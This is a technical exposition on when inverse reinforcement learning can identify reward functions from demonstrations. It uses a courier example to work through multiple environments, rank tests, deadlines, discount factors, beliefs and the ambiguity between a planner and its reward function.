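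Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, relies on a result of this kind. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. The classifier's score is the sum of a state-only reward and a shaping term, and training is meant to separate the true reward from the value of what follows. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment the best possible score is $\ln\pi(a \mid s)$, which an observer could also get by counting actions. The split into reward and shaping is then unique up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, chains of links connect all the states, and training fully succeeds. If the reward may depend on the action, every shaped version of it fits, however well the classifier performs.

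A deadline can help to identify rewards even when they depend on actions as well as states. In 2021, Kim and colleagues studied agents that act for a fixed number of steps, with rewards that don't change over time. The last choice before the deadline depends only on immediate rewards and a known final payoff, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later, so changes in behaviour over time help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues extend this result to environments where chance affects which state comes next. The rewards are identified up to an added constant if the agent can be in any of the states just before the deadline, and if its possible plans divide the time among the states in enough different ways. The first courier's town doesn't meet these conditions. That courier never returns to the start, so adding the same number to both rewards there would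 never change a choice.

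## Demonstrations in several environments

The courier's choice between two actions depends on each action's immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. In a single environment, the observer learns only about this sum, so they cannot determine any state's soft value. In a second environment where the future has a different weight, the immediate rewards stay the same but the sum changes, and the size of the change shows how much the future is worth.

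### The courier at two discount rates

Suppose the observer has watched the soft-optimal courier with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, and now watches a second courier who has the same rewards but a discount rate of 0.5. At the shop the two behave alike, because both roads lead home and nothing follows. The shop therefore has the same soft value $V$ for both. At the start they differ. The first courier visits the shop 69 times in 100 and the second only 39 times, which gives the log-odds

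$$r_{\text{shop}} + 0.9\,V - r_{\text{direct}} = 0.814, \qquad r_{\text{shop}} + 0.5\,V - r_{\text{direct}} = -0.437.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes both rewards and leaves $0.4\,V = 1.251$, so $V = 3.127$. The rewards at the shop follow from how often the couriers take each road there:

$$r_{\text{careful}} = 3.127 + \ln 0.881 = 3, \qquad r_{\text{careless}} = 3.127 + \ln 0.119 = 1.$$

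Putting $V$ back into the first equation gives $r_{\text{direct}} - r_{\text{shop}} = 2$. The observer now has three equations instead of two for the four rewards. The only thing left undetermined is a constant added to both rewards at the start, because the couriers never return there. Those two rewards could be 2 and 0, or 7 and 5.

All this assumes that the two couriers share the same rewards. The data can sometimes rule this out. If the second courier took the careful road on only 70 per cent of visits to the shop, no common reward function would fit. But suppose the second courier's reward for the direct road is 2.4 instead of 2. The second log-odds would then be −0.837, and the observer would calculate a shop value of 4.127 and rewards of 4 and 2 there, with no way to detect the mistake from the data.

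### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues give a general condition. Let the two environments have the same states and actions, with transition probabilities $P$ and $\tilde P$ and discount rates $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

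can hold only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. They prove that if a pair has this property, the soft-optimal policies in the two environments determine the reward up to a constant, as long as any common reward fits them at all.

To prove it, suppose that two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ both produce both policies. In the first environment they have soft values $V$ and $V'$. The formula from the previous section expresses each reward as the logarithm of the policy plus a term in the soft value. The policy is the same for both, so the logarithms cancel when we subtract, and with $w = V - V'$,

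$$R(s,a) - R'(s,a) = w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s').$$

The same subtraction in the second environment gives $R - R'$ in terms of $\tilde w$. Equating the two expressions for $R - R'$ gives the equation above, so either $w$ or $\tilde w$ must be constant. If $w = c$, then $R - R' = c - \gamma c$ for every state and action, so the rewards differ only by a constant. The same argument applies if $\tilde w$ is constant.

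The courier's town fails the condition. Let $w$ and $\tilde w$ both be 1 at the start and 0 everywhere else. No road leads to the start, so both sides of the equation are 1 there and 0 elsewhere, yet neither function is constant. This is the same free level at the start that appeared earlier.

Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They first ran a fitting program from six random starting points, using only the policy for a discount rate of 0.95. Each run found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true ones. When they added the policy for a discount rate of 0.25, all six runs came close to the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

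### Changing where actions lead

The second environment can also differ in its transitions. Suppose the first courier still has $\gamma = 0.9$, but roadworks cause 4 of every 9 trips to the shop to end at home for a week. Setting out for the shop now leads to a future worth $0.9 \times \tfrac59\,V = 0.5\,V$. The log-odds at the start are therefore −0.437, the same as for the impatient courier, and the observer can calculate the shop's value in the same way.

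This works only if setting out for the shop has the same reward however the trip ends. If being turned back has its own unknown reward, the second equation gains an unknown and the two equations no longer determine the value of the shop. More generally, when rewards may depend on the next state, potential shaping preserves behaviour under any transition probabilities, so observing the courier under many different probabilities can't rule it out. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Changing the discount rate can help rule out shaping. The shaping formula contains $\gamma$, so a reward shaped for $\gamma = 0.9$ is not correctly shaped for $\gamma = 0.5$.

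Some changes to the environment alter what the courier does but reveal nothing new about the rewards. If the careful road closes, the value of the shop falls by 2.127, whatever the level of the rewards there, and the log-odds at the start fall by 0.9 × 2.127 to −1.1. An observer who has watched the courier in the original town can calculate the new log-odds without watching the courier again.

### A rank test

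The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check as it stands, because it concerns every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent calculation. Let $n$ be the number of states and $P^i_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. Two soft-optimal experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant exactly when

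$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. The two experts have $2n$ unknown soft values, $n$ each, and the constant always leaves one number free, so the test requires a rank of $2n-1$. For the courier's town, with home as a third state whose reward is also unknown, the rank is 4 and the test requires 5. A third expert adds another $n$ unknowns and raises the requirement to $3n-1$.

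If the experts differ only in their discount rates, the test simplifies to whether the matrices $P_{a_1}-P_a$, stacked for all actions $a$, have rank $n-1$. The same condition determines whether a single expert is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. In a town where moves are deterministic, chains of links must therefore connect all the states, as before.

This is enough to force $w$ and $\tilde w$ to be constant. Subtracting the equation for action $a$ from the one for $a_1$ leaves $(P_{a_1}-P_a)(\gamma_1 w - \gamma_2\tilde w) = 0$, so $\gamma_1 w - \gamma_2\tilde w$ must be some constant $c$. The original equation then reduces to $w - \tilde w = c$. Because the two discount rates differ, these two equations have only constant solutions. The courier who works day after day between a depot, a shop and a home meets the condition, so watching that courier at two discount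 rates would determine the rewards of all five roads up to one constant, without assuming that rewards depend only on the place.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also met the rank requirement, both when the two experts' moves went astray at different rates and when only their discount rates differed.

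Environments always fail if they have an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If the courier received 5 extra on every rainy day, its behavior would not change, and no number of experts in other climates would reveal the bonus. Such variables are common in economics. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, with 20 levels each of capital and productivity, or 400 states. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Rewards that depend on productivity alone can account for only 19 of the missing 247. The two environments differed only in how much productivity varied, which probably explains most of the rest.

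Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (the firm's sales, its remaining capital and its investment) removed the ambiguity. The observer then had only three weights to find, and two experts' demonstrations determined them exactly, with no free constant. That precision comes largely from the restriction, so it depends on how well the three quantities were chosen.

### A deadline as a second environment

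When the task has a deadline, as in the work of Kim and colleagues, demonstrations from one courier can replace those from several experts. The rewards stay the same throughout the working day, but each number of steps remaining acts like a separate environment with its own future.

The deadline reduces the ambiguity only if the rewards stay the same through the day. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states in a lemma that if the rewards can change from step to step, any function of state and time that is 0 at the deadline can be the soft value. The ambiguity is then as large as it was without a deadline.

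The town with the depot shows how a deadline helps. Suppose again that the courier can't return from the shop to the depot, which left even rewards that depend only on the place ambiguous. Now let the day last seven steps from the depot, without discounting or a final payoff. With $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of how often the courier takes one complete route relative to another is the difference between their total rewards. The courier's last choice at the depot shows the gap between the two roads there, so only the level of the rewards in each place is unknown. Three routes are enough to compare the levels:

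| Route | Steps from the depot | Steps from home | Steps from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, shop, home, depot, shop, home, depot | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Depot, home, depot, shop, home, depot, home | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Depot, home, depot, home, depot, home, depot | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first route replaces one of the steps from home in the second route with a step from the shop, so the difference between their total rewards shows how the reward for the shop compares with the reward for home. The third route replaces the second route's step from the shop with one from the depot, so the difference between their totals shows how the depot compares with the shop. Every route has seven steps, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these differences, and only that constant remains undetermined.

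Cao and colleagues require in general that the possible plans divide the time among the states in enough different ways. This means that if we list the discounted time each plan spends in each state, the lists must have rank $n$, as the three rows of the table do. The other condition is that the agent can be in any state with one step left. If only this second condition holds, the reward remains ambiguous.

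In a deterministic environment, a long enough deadline meets both conditions if the start lies on two round trips whose lengths have no common factor. If the trips take $p$ and $q$ steps and every state is within $d$ steps of the start, then $pq + d$ steps suffice. From the depot, the round trips take two and three steps and every place is within one step, which gives the $2 \cdot 3 + 1 = 7$ steps above.

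In some towns, including the first courier's, the conditions fail however long the day is. A courier who alternates between a depot and customers spends every second step at the depot under any plan, so the observer can't compare the depot's level with the customers'. Even where the conditions hold, the observer needs a lot of data, because the policy changes with the time of day. Cao and colleagues note that estimating the policy takes many complete days instead of one long record.

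### Optimal demonstrators in chosen environments

If the courier always takes the best action, each new environment adds only inequalities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can design the environments can still measure rewards that depend only on the state.

Their method first finds the best and the worst state by elimination. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of each pair forever or move to the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates. Then, from every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Suppose the depot is worth 0, the shop 1.95 and home 2.71. The agent leaves the shop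 for the gamble when the chance of getting home is above 72 per cent, so the shop's value lies 72 per cent of the way from the depot's to home's. These are the lotteries of the earlier section on trajectories, built into the environment. Each new environment can halve the range in which every state's value might lie, so the experimenter could measure 1,000 states to within 0.01 of the full range in about 27 environments in all.

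The measurements determine where each reward lies between the lowest and the highest, but not the distance between those two. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change optimal behaviour in any environment that never ends. An observer can infer the scale from a soft-optimal agent's behaviour only if they know $\beta$. A constant reward also fits any optimal behaviour in any number of environments, so the experimenter has to assume that the agent's reward is not constant.

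Few experimenters can move an agent anywhere they like, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a limited set of environments, such as the mazes an experimenter can make by placing walls. They simulated mazes of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. Even the best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. Placing walls helps because it changes the distances between squares. If the agent prefers a nearby square to a better one that is eleven steps away, the experimenter learns how the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who chooses each new environment to rule out as many reward functions as possible needs only slightly more environments than the best possible plan would.

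In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward for each task to the unknown one, much like offering the courier a bonus. The direct trip returns 2 and the careful one 2.7, so an optimal courier switches to the direct trip when the bonus for it exceeds 0.7. The known bonus sets the scale of the unknown reward, leaving only a constant undetermined. But in the courier's own town, no bonus would reveal the level of the rewards at the shop, because shaping leaves the return of every trip unchanged, with or without the bonus.

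If the experimenter can choose both environments and bonuses, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of states. When someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward. If the tasks are all the same, for example, the learner can copy the first demonstration without learning anything more about the reward. Amin and colleagues therefore count how often the learner makes a mistake larger than $\varepsilon$ and needs a new demonstration. With $d$ unknown rewards, their method makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes over any sequence of tasks, and some sequences force every method to make on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Once no task could cause another such mistake, the learner has identified every reward to within $\varepsilon$.

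### Similar environments magnify errors

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the policies exactly. When the observer has to estimate them, two environments that are too similar can be nearly useless, even if they satisfy every condition. To find the value of the shop, the observer divided a difference in log-odds by 0.4, the difference between the discount rates. If the second rate had been 0.89, the observer would have divided by 0.01, which multiplies any error in the log-odds by 100. The table shows the effect when the observer sees 10,000 departures from the start at each rate, with the first rate fixed at 0.9.

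| Second discount rate | Log-odds of visiting the shop | Standard error of the shop's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.000 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.437 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.502 | 0.30 |
| 0.89 | 0.783 | 3.1 |

In the last row, the error is as large as the value itself. Matching the precision of the second row would take about 1,700 times as much data. If the observer overestimates the shop's value by 1, both rewards at the shop come out 1 too high, and the reward for the step to the shop, relative to going directly home, comes out 0.9 too low. These errors are potential shaping, so the estimated rewards still predict the courier's behaviour correctly at $\gamma = 0.9$ but incorrectly elsewhere.

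For larger environments, Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the system of equations, each of which measures how much the data change when the unknowns change in a particular direction. The smallest is always 0, because of the free constant. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward.

Small random errors in estimated transition probabilities usually raise the rank of the matrix, so two environments that fail the rank test can appear to pass it. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one and there are $k$ actions, the true environments pass the rank test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is above $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount rate. With 5 actions and a discount rate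 of 0.9, the threshold is about $2.8\,\varepsilon$.

An observer who can choose the environments should therefore pick ones whose differences reveal more about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) measures how sensitive a soft-optimal expert's policy in each environment is to each possible change in the reward. No number of demonstrations can reveal a change that doesn't affect the policy, and the observer needs many to detect one that affects it only weakly. The method first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. The guarantees assume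 a known $\beta$ and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

### Other players as part of the environment

In a game, a player's environment includes the other players, so one player can create new environments for another by changing strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a mix of actions and a soft-optimal follower responds.

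Suppose an inspector watches the careless road on some days. The careful road is worth 3 to the courier, and the careless one is worth 1 without the inspector and −4 with the inspector. The courier chooses a road before knowing whether the inspector is there. If the inspector is there one day in five, the careless road is worth 0 on average, and the log-odds of taking the careful road are 3. A courier who doesn't care about inspections and values the careless road at 0 would behave the same way for as long as the inspector kept to this routine. If the inspector starts coming every second day, the log-odds rise to 4.5 for the first courier and stay at 3 for the second.

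Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no fixed strategy for the leader reveals enough to choose a nearly optimal strategy, even with unlimited observations. Their method instead repeatedly chooses the most informative strategy. The leader's loss from relying on the estimated reward then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ observations, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

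Villin and colleagues obtain a faster rate for a single agent, roughly $1/n$ after $n$ rounds of demonstrations. The rates differ because a single agent who optimises a slightly wrong reward stays near the maximum of a smooth function, so the loss grows with the square of the error, whereas a leader who slightly misjudges the follower can lose an amount proportional to the error.

In a simulated game between rangers and poachers, the method of Bergerault and colleagues did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some alternatives could sample from an equilibrium that a real ranger would not know. The results cover games in which each side makes a single choice per round. How to choose informative strategies in games with several steps is an open problem.

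## Unknown discounting, beliefs and rationality

So far, the observer has known how steeply the courier discounts the future, what the courier believes about the town, and how the courier turns rewards into choices. In practice, the observer can't see any of these. A wrong assumption about any one of them changes the inferred reward function, often without worsening the fit.

### The discount rate

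The soft-optimal courier with $\gamma = 0.9$ visits the shop on 69 mornings in 100. A courier with $\gamma = 0$ would do the same if the reward for the step to the shop were 2.814 instead of 0, because 2.814 is the first courier's discounted value of being at the shop. For any discount factor $\gamma$, a reward of $2.814 - 3.127\gamma$ for that step produces the same behaviour.

Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount rate. Magnac and Thesmar proved that every rate below 1 fits the data perfectly with some set of payoffs. Researchers therefore usually assume a plausible value, such as 0.95, although estimates differ widely between groups of people and kinds of choice.

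A common remedy is to find something that changes future payoffs but not present ones, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Suppose the careful road sometimes closes, and the courier hears about it before setting out. As we saw earlier, a closure lowers the shop's value by 2.127, which the observer can calculate from the choices at the shop, and lowers the log-odds of setting out for the shop from 0.814 to −1.1. An observer who doesn't know the discount rate can now work it out:

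$$\gamma = \frac{0.814+1.1}{2.127} = 0.9.$$

This assumes that the closure leaves the rewards at the start and on the careless road unchanged. If the closure also made the walk to the shop more crowded and unpleasant, the observer would overestimate $\gamma$. The observer could detect the mistake from the data only if the log-odds fell by 2.127 or more, since no $\gamma$ below 1 could produce a drop that large.

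*Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) describes a case that Finkelstein and colleagues studied. Patients with a certain American drug insurance plan paid 25 per cent of their costs while their yearly total was between \$275 and \$2,510, and the full cost from there up to \$5,726. A forward-looking patient would cut back as the total approached \$2,510, while a patient who ignored the future would cut back only after passing it. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is worth the same to the patient at different yearly totals.

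Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction does not always determine the discount rate. The closure changes only what happens one step ahead, but when a change has effects over several steps, patient and impatient people can react to it in the same way. For example, suppose that going to the shop brings a bonus worth 1 at the next step and a charge worth 1 at the step after that, whatever else the courier does. This raises the log-odds of going to the shop by $\gamma - \gamma^2$, which is 0.09 both when $\gamma = 0.9$ and when $\gamma = 0.1$. The two effects are equally small because the impatient courier hardly cares about either payment and the bonus and charge nearly cancel for the patient one.

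In general, an exclusion restriction gives one equation in which the discount rate is the only unknown. If rates arbitrarily close to 1 are ruled out, then under mild conditions only finitely many rates solve it. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, both 0.34 and 0.95 are solutions. If taking the reference action $\rho$ times in a row erases the effect of the current choice on the state, the equation has at most $\rho$ solutions. In Rust's 1987 study of a manager who replaces bus engines, $\rho$ is 1, because a new engine resets the mileage whatever the manager did before. A single restriction would therefore be enough to identify the manager's discount rate.

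These results assume the researcher knows the distribution of the random shocks and, up to a constant, the reference action's payoff in every state. Norets and Tang showed that if the shocks may have almost any distribution, every discount rate between 0 and 1 fits the data. Several exclusion restrictions can help, since the true rate must solve all of their equations.

### Discounting that is not exponential

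A single discount rate also assumes that people discount exponentially, giving weight $\gamma^t$ to a reward $t$ steps away. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weight $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit at the step after that is worth 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth

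$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than staying at home for 0. Once the person has joined, however, exercising is worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, and going home is better. Such reversals cannot happen under exponential discounting, and it is the only form of discounting that rules them out.

The person's behavior depends on how they deal with the reversal. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. An observer who sees someone join and go straight home, and assumes that this person discounts exponentially and acts optimally, has to conclude that paying the membership fee is not unpleasant at all.

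Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from either naive or sophisticated people who choose with logit noise identify the reward function up to a version of potential shaping adapted to the discount function. This leaves one number per state free, as before. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, so it covers only environments that end within a fixed number of steps.

This freedom matters if the observer regards hyperbolic discounting as a weakness and wants to know what would be best for the courier at a steady discount rate of 0.9. With $k = 1$, the courier gives half weight to the next step. If the courier chooses with logit noise and $\beta = 1$, and expects to take the best road from the shop, the log-odds of going there are $0 + \tfrac{3}{2} - 2 = -0.5$. Raising the reward for the step to the shop to 1.5 and lowering the two rewards at the shop from 3 and 1 to 0 and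 −2 changes neither these log-odds nor the choice at the shop. But at the steady rate of 0.9, the careful trip is better under the original rewards, by 2.7 to 2, while going directly home is better under the new ones, by 2 to 1.5.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment that ends, for any reward function there is another that produces the same demonstrations but has a different optimal policy at the chosen exponential discount rate. The exception is when that rate equals the weight the demonstrator gives to the next step. Even then, the problem arises in some environments if the demonstrator's weights on later steps differ from the exponential ones.

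This happens because the discounting changes between observation and use, so it also happens if an observer watches a courier who discounts exponentially at a rate of 0.5 and then plans for a rate of 0.9. Hyperbolic discounting is worse because no exponential rate matches it at every distance. The theorem also leaves open whether the exponential plan is the right one. The gym member first wants to exercise and later wants to go home, and the data do not show which wish should count.

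### What the demonstrator believes

The courier acts on what they believe about the town. Suppose the careful road is always open, but a courier who is new to the town believes it is open only half the time. This courier expects the shop to be worth halfway between 3.127 and 1, or 2.063, so they set out for it on 46 mornings in 100. An observer who assumes the courier knows the road is open will infer a reward of −0.96 for the step to the shop, because a well-informed courier with that reward would behave in exactly the same way.

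Beliefs add far more unknowns than rewards do. Rawat and Rust calculate that an agent's beliefs about where actions lead consist of about 100,000 numbers in an environment with 100 states and 10 actions. Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which can be estimated from data. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating any probabilities, implicitly make the same assumption.

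When rewards are known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they put some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. They could then infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances. They concluded that servers play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. This conclusion is convincing only if servers choose well given their beliefs, since a server with accurate beliefs and poor judgement might aim the same way. Rawat and Rust note that there is little work on telling these two explanations apart.

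An observer could also ask the courier what they expect. If the courier says the road is open half the time, an observer who knows the other three rewards can recover the correct reward of 0 for the step to the shop. If the stated probability is off by 10 percentage points, the inferred reward is off by 0.19. Stated expectations only replace the assumption about beliefs, so they don't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, even if the courier reports them perfectly. People may also act on different expectations from the ones they state, and the observer can detect this from choices only if the observer already knows something about the rewards.

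Another approach is to tell the courier that the road is always open. The misinformed courier will then visit the shop 69 times in 100, while the one who dislikes the walk will still visit it 46 times. This approach assumes another exclusion restriction, that the news changes the courier's expectations without changing any reward.

### Planners and rewards

All these inferences assume that we know how the courier pursues the reward, except for one unknown such as the discount rate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what can be inferred without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks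 for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and return $\pi$. The table shows four pairs that fit a courier who always goes to the shop and then takes the careful road.

| Planner | Directly home | Step to the shop | Careful road | Careless road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trip with the highest return | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
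| Takes the trip with the lowest return | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Follows this route whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the careful trip has the lowest of the three returns, −2.7. More generally, for any planner $p$ we can define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so the reversed planner with the negated reward function always fits the data as well as the original pair. When the planner is known, the data often leave a positive factor on the reward function undetermined, but when the planner is unknown, that factor can also be negative.

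This is a serious problem for an assistant that tries to help the courier. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that if any reward function is possible, then whatever the assistant does, its worst-case loss across reward functions is at least half that of the worst possible behaviour.

### Whether simplicity helps

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that the unwanted pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

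The argument starts from the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into a planner that always returns it, paired with a reward of zero. The program for this new pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest one. A similar argument applies to the planner that takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for all others. The reversed pair only requires negating both parts.

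This also means that simplicity can't determine which part of a description to call the reward, though it may lead us to the right description of the courier. A reward function describes behaviour much more compactly than a long list of actions does, but the fixed planner doesn't need a list. It can contain the courier's four rewards and a program that finds the best trip, and still count as a planner that ignores the reward it receives.

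The proof does depend on what "slightly longer" means. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which each of these conversions takes few symbols. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so even when two pairs have comparable complexity, one that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. However, we have no reason to expect this difference to favour the true reward function, since reversing a single comparison turns a program that picks the best trip into one that picks the worst.

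Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the unwanted ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. As evidence, they point out that a realistic planner has to include detailed biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them.

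The evidence shows that a reasonable pair contains many details, but the conjecture requires details that the policy doesn't contain. A complete policy includes what people would say if asked about their own mistakes, which might supply many of those details. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that such statements vary with a person's history and how the question is asked, so someone still has to choose which statements count. Nobody knows how many bits that choice requires, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on the number, because the reversed pair and the reasonable one are about equally complex.

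### Whether more environments help

When the planner is known, watching the courier in a second town can remove most of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this need not work when the planner is unknown, though they don't state a theorem about it. For the reversed pair, the proof is short. Let the planner take both an environment $E$ and a reward function, and define $(-p)(E,R) = p(E,-R)$. Then

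$$(-p)(E,-R) = p(E,R) \quad \text{for every } E,$$

so the two pairs predict the same behaviour in every town. The planner that ignores the reward also survives, because it can store the courier's rewards and calculate the best trip in each new town.

New environments can rule out some less flexible planners. A courier who followed the same route everywhere, for example, would keep trying the careful road after it closed. New environments therefore help once we restrict the planner, as the earlier identification theorems do by assuming an optimal or soft-optimal agent. This assumption excludes the reversed planner from the start.

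### What can replace full rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions we cannot get from observation alone about what people want or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging his hand from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that his hand is even better. These two reward functions are negatives of each other. Looking at how Alice reaches her decision could show which one she has, but only if we can tell which part of the process represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour. In practice we would also watch her in other situations and interpret what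 we saw using assumptions we already make about people.

We could assume that the courier is more likely to take better actions than worse ones. This rules out the reversed planner and the planner that ignores rewards. It does not rule out the planner in the last row of the table, because that planner belongs to a courier with a discount rate of 0. Only an assumption about discounting can exclude it.

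A weaker assumption is that we know an upper limit on how much a demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume such a limit for each of several demonstrators and keep every reward function that respects all the limits. If we know that a courier who takes the careful trip loses at most 0.5, we can reject the negated rewards, under which that trip loses 1.8. We also need to fix the scale of the rewards, because dividing the negated rewards by 5 reduces the loss to 0.36, which is within the limit. Kim and colleagues do this by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

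Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. Even poor demonstrators are useful, because a reward function that greatly overvalues something they didn't do would imply that they lost more reward than their assumed limit allows. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators, with limits close to their actual losses, can reveal which rewards make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to following that policy. A reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies every limit, so avoiding it requires further criteria. The limits are normative assumptions, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward function.

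One could also learn the planner from tasks with known rewards and then apply it to other tasks, assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested an approach that learns the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and found serious practical difficulties.

### How wrong the model may be

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate ask when an observer with unlimited data will still infer a good enough reward function, even though the demonstrator follows a different model from the one the observer assumes. The table gives their answers for the case where the observer knows the environment and the discount rate.

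| Observer's assumption | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes the optimal actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong β |

In an example of the middle row, tiredness leads the courier to visit the shop on only 60 per cent of mornings, and to take the careful road from there on only 55 per cent of visits. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality gets the sizes of the rewards wrong but still finds that the careful trip is best. The condition fails if a bias makes a worse action the most common one. For example, the hyperbolic courier goes directly home 62 times in 100, although the trip by the shop is better at a rate of 0.9.

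Skalse and Abate prove, however, that for all three models no error about the discount rate or the environment is small enough to guarantee a nearly correct reward function, because potential shaping can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the true rate is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Rewards of 2 for going directly home, 0.03 for the step to the shop, and 3 and 1 at the shop then fit the soft-optimal courier's behaviour, and at the true rate they still make the careful trip better than going directly home. But rewards of 2, 91.81, −100.13 and −102.13 fit equally well. At the true rate, the careful trip returns only 1.70 under these rewards, so going directly home looks better.

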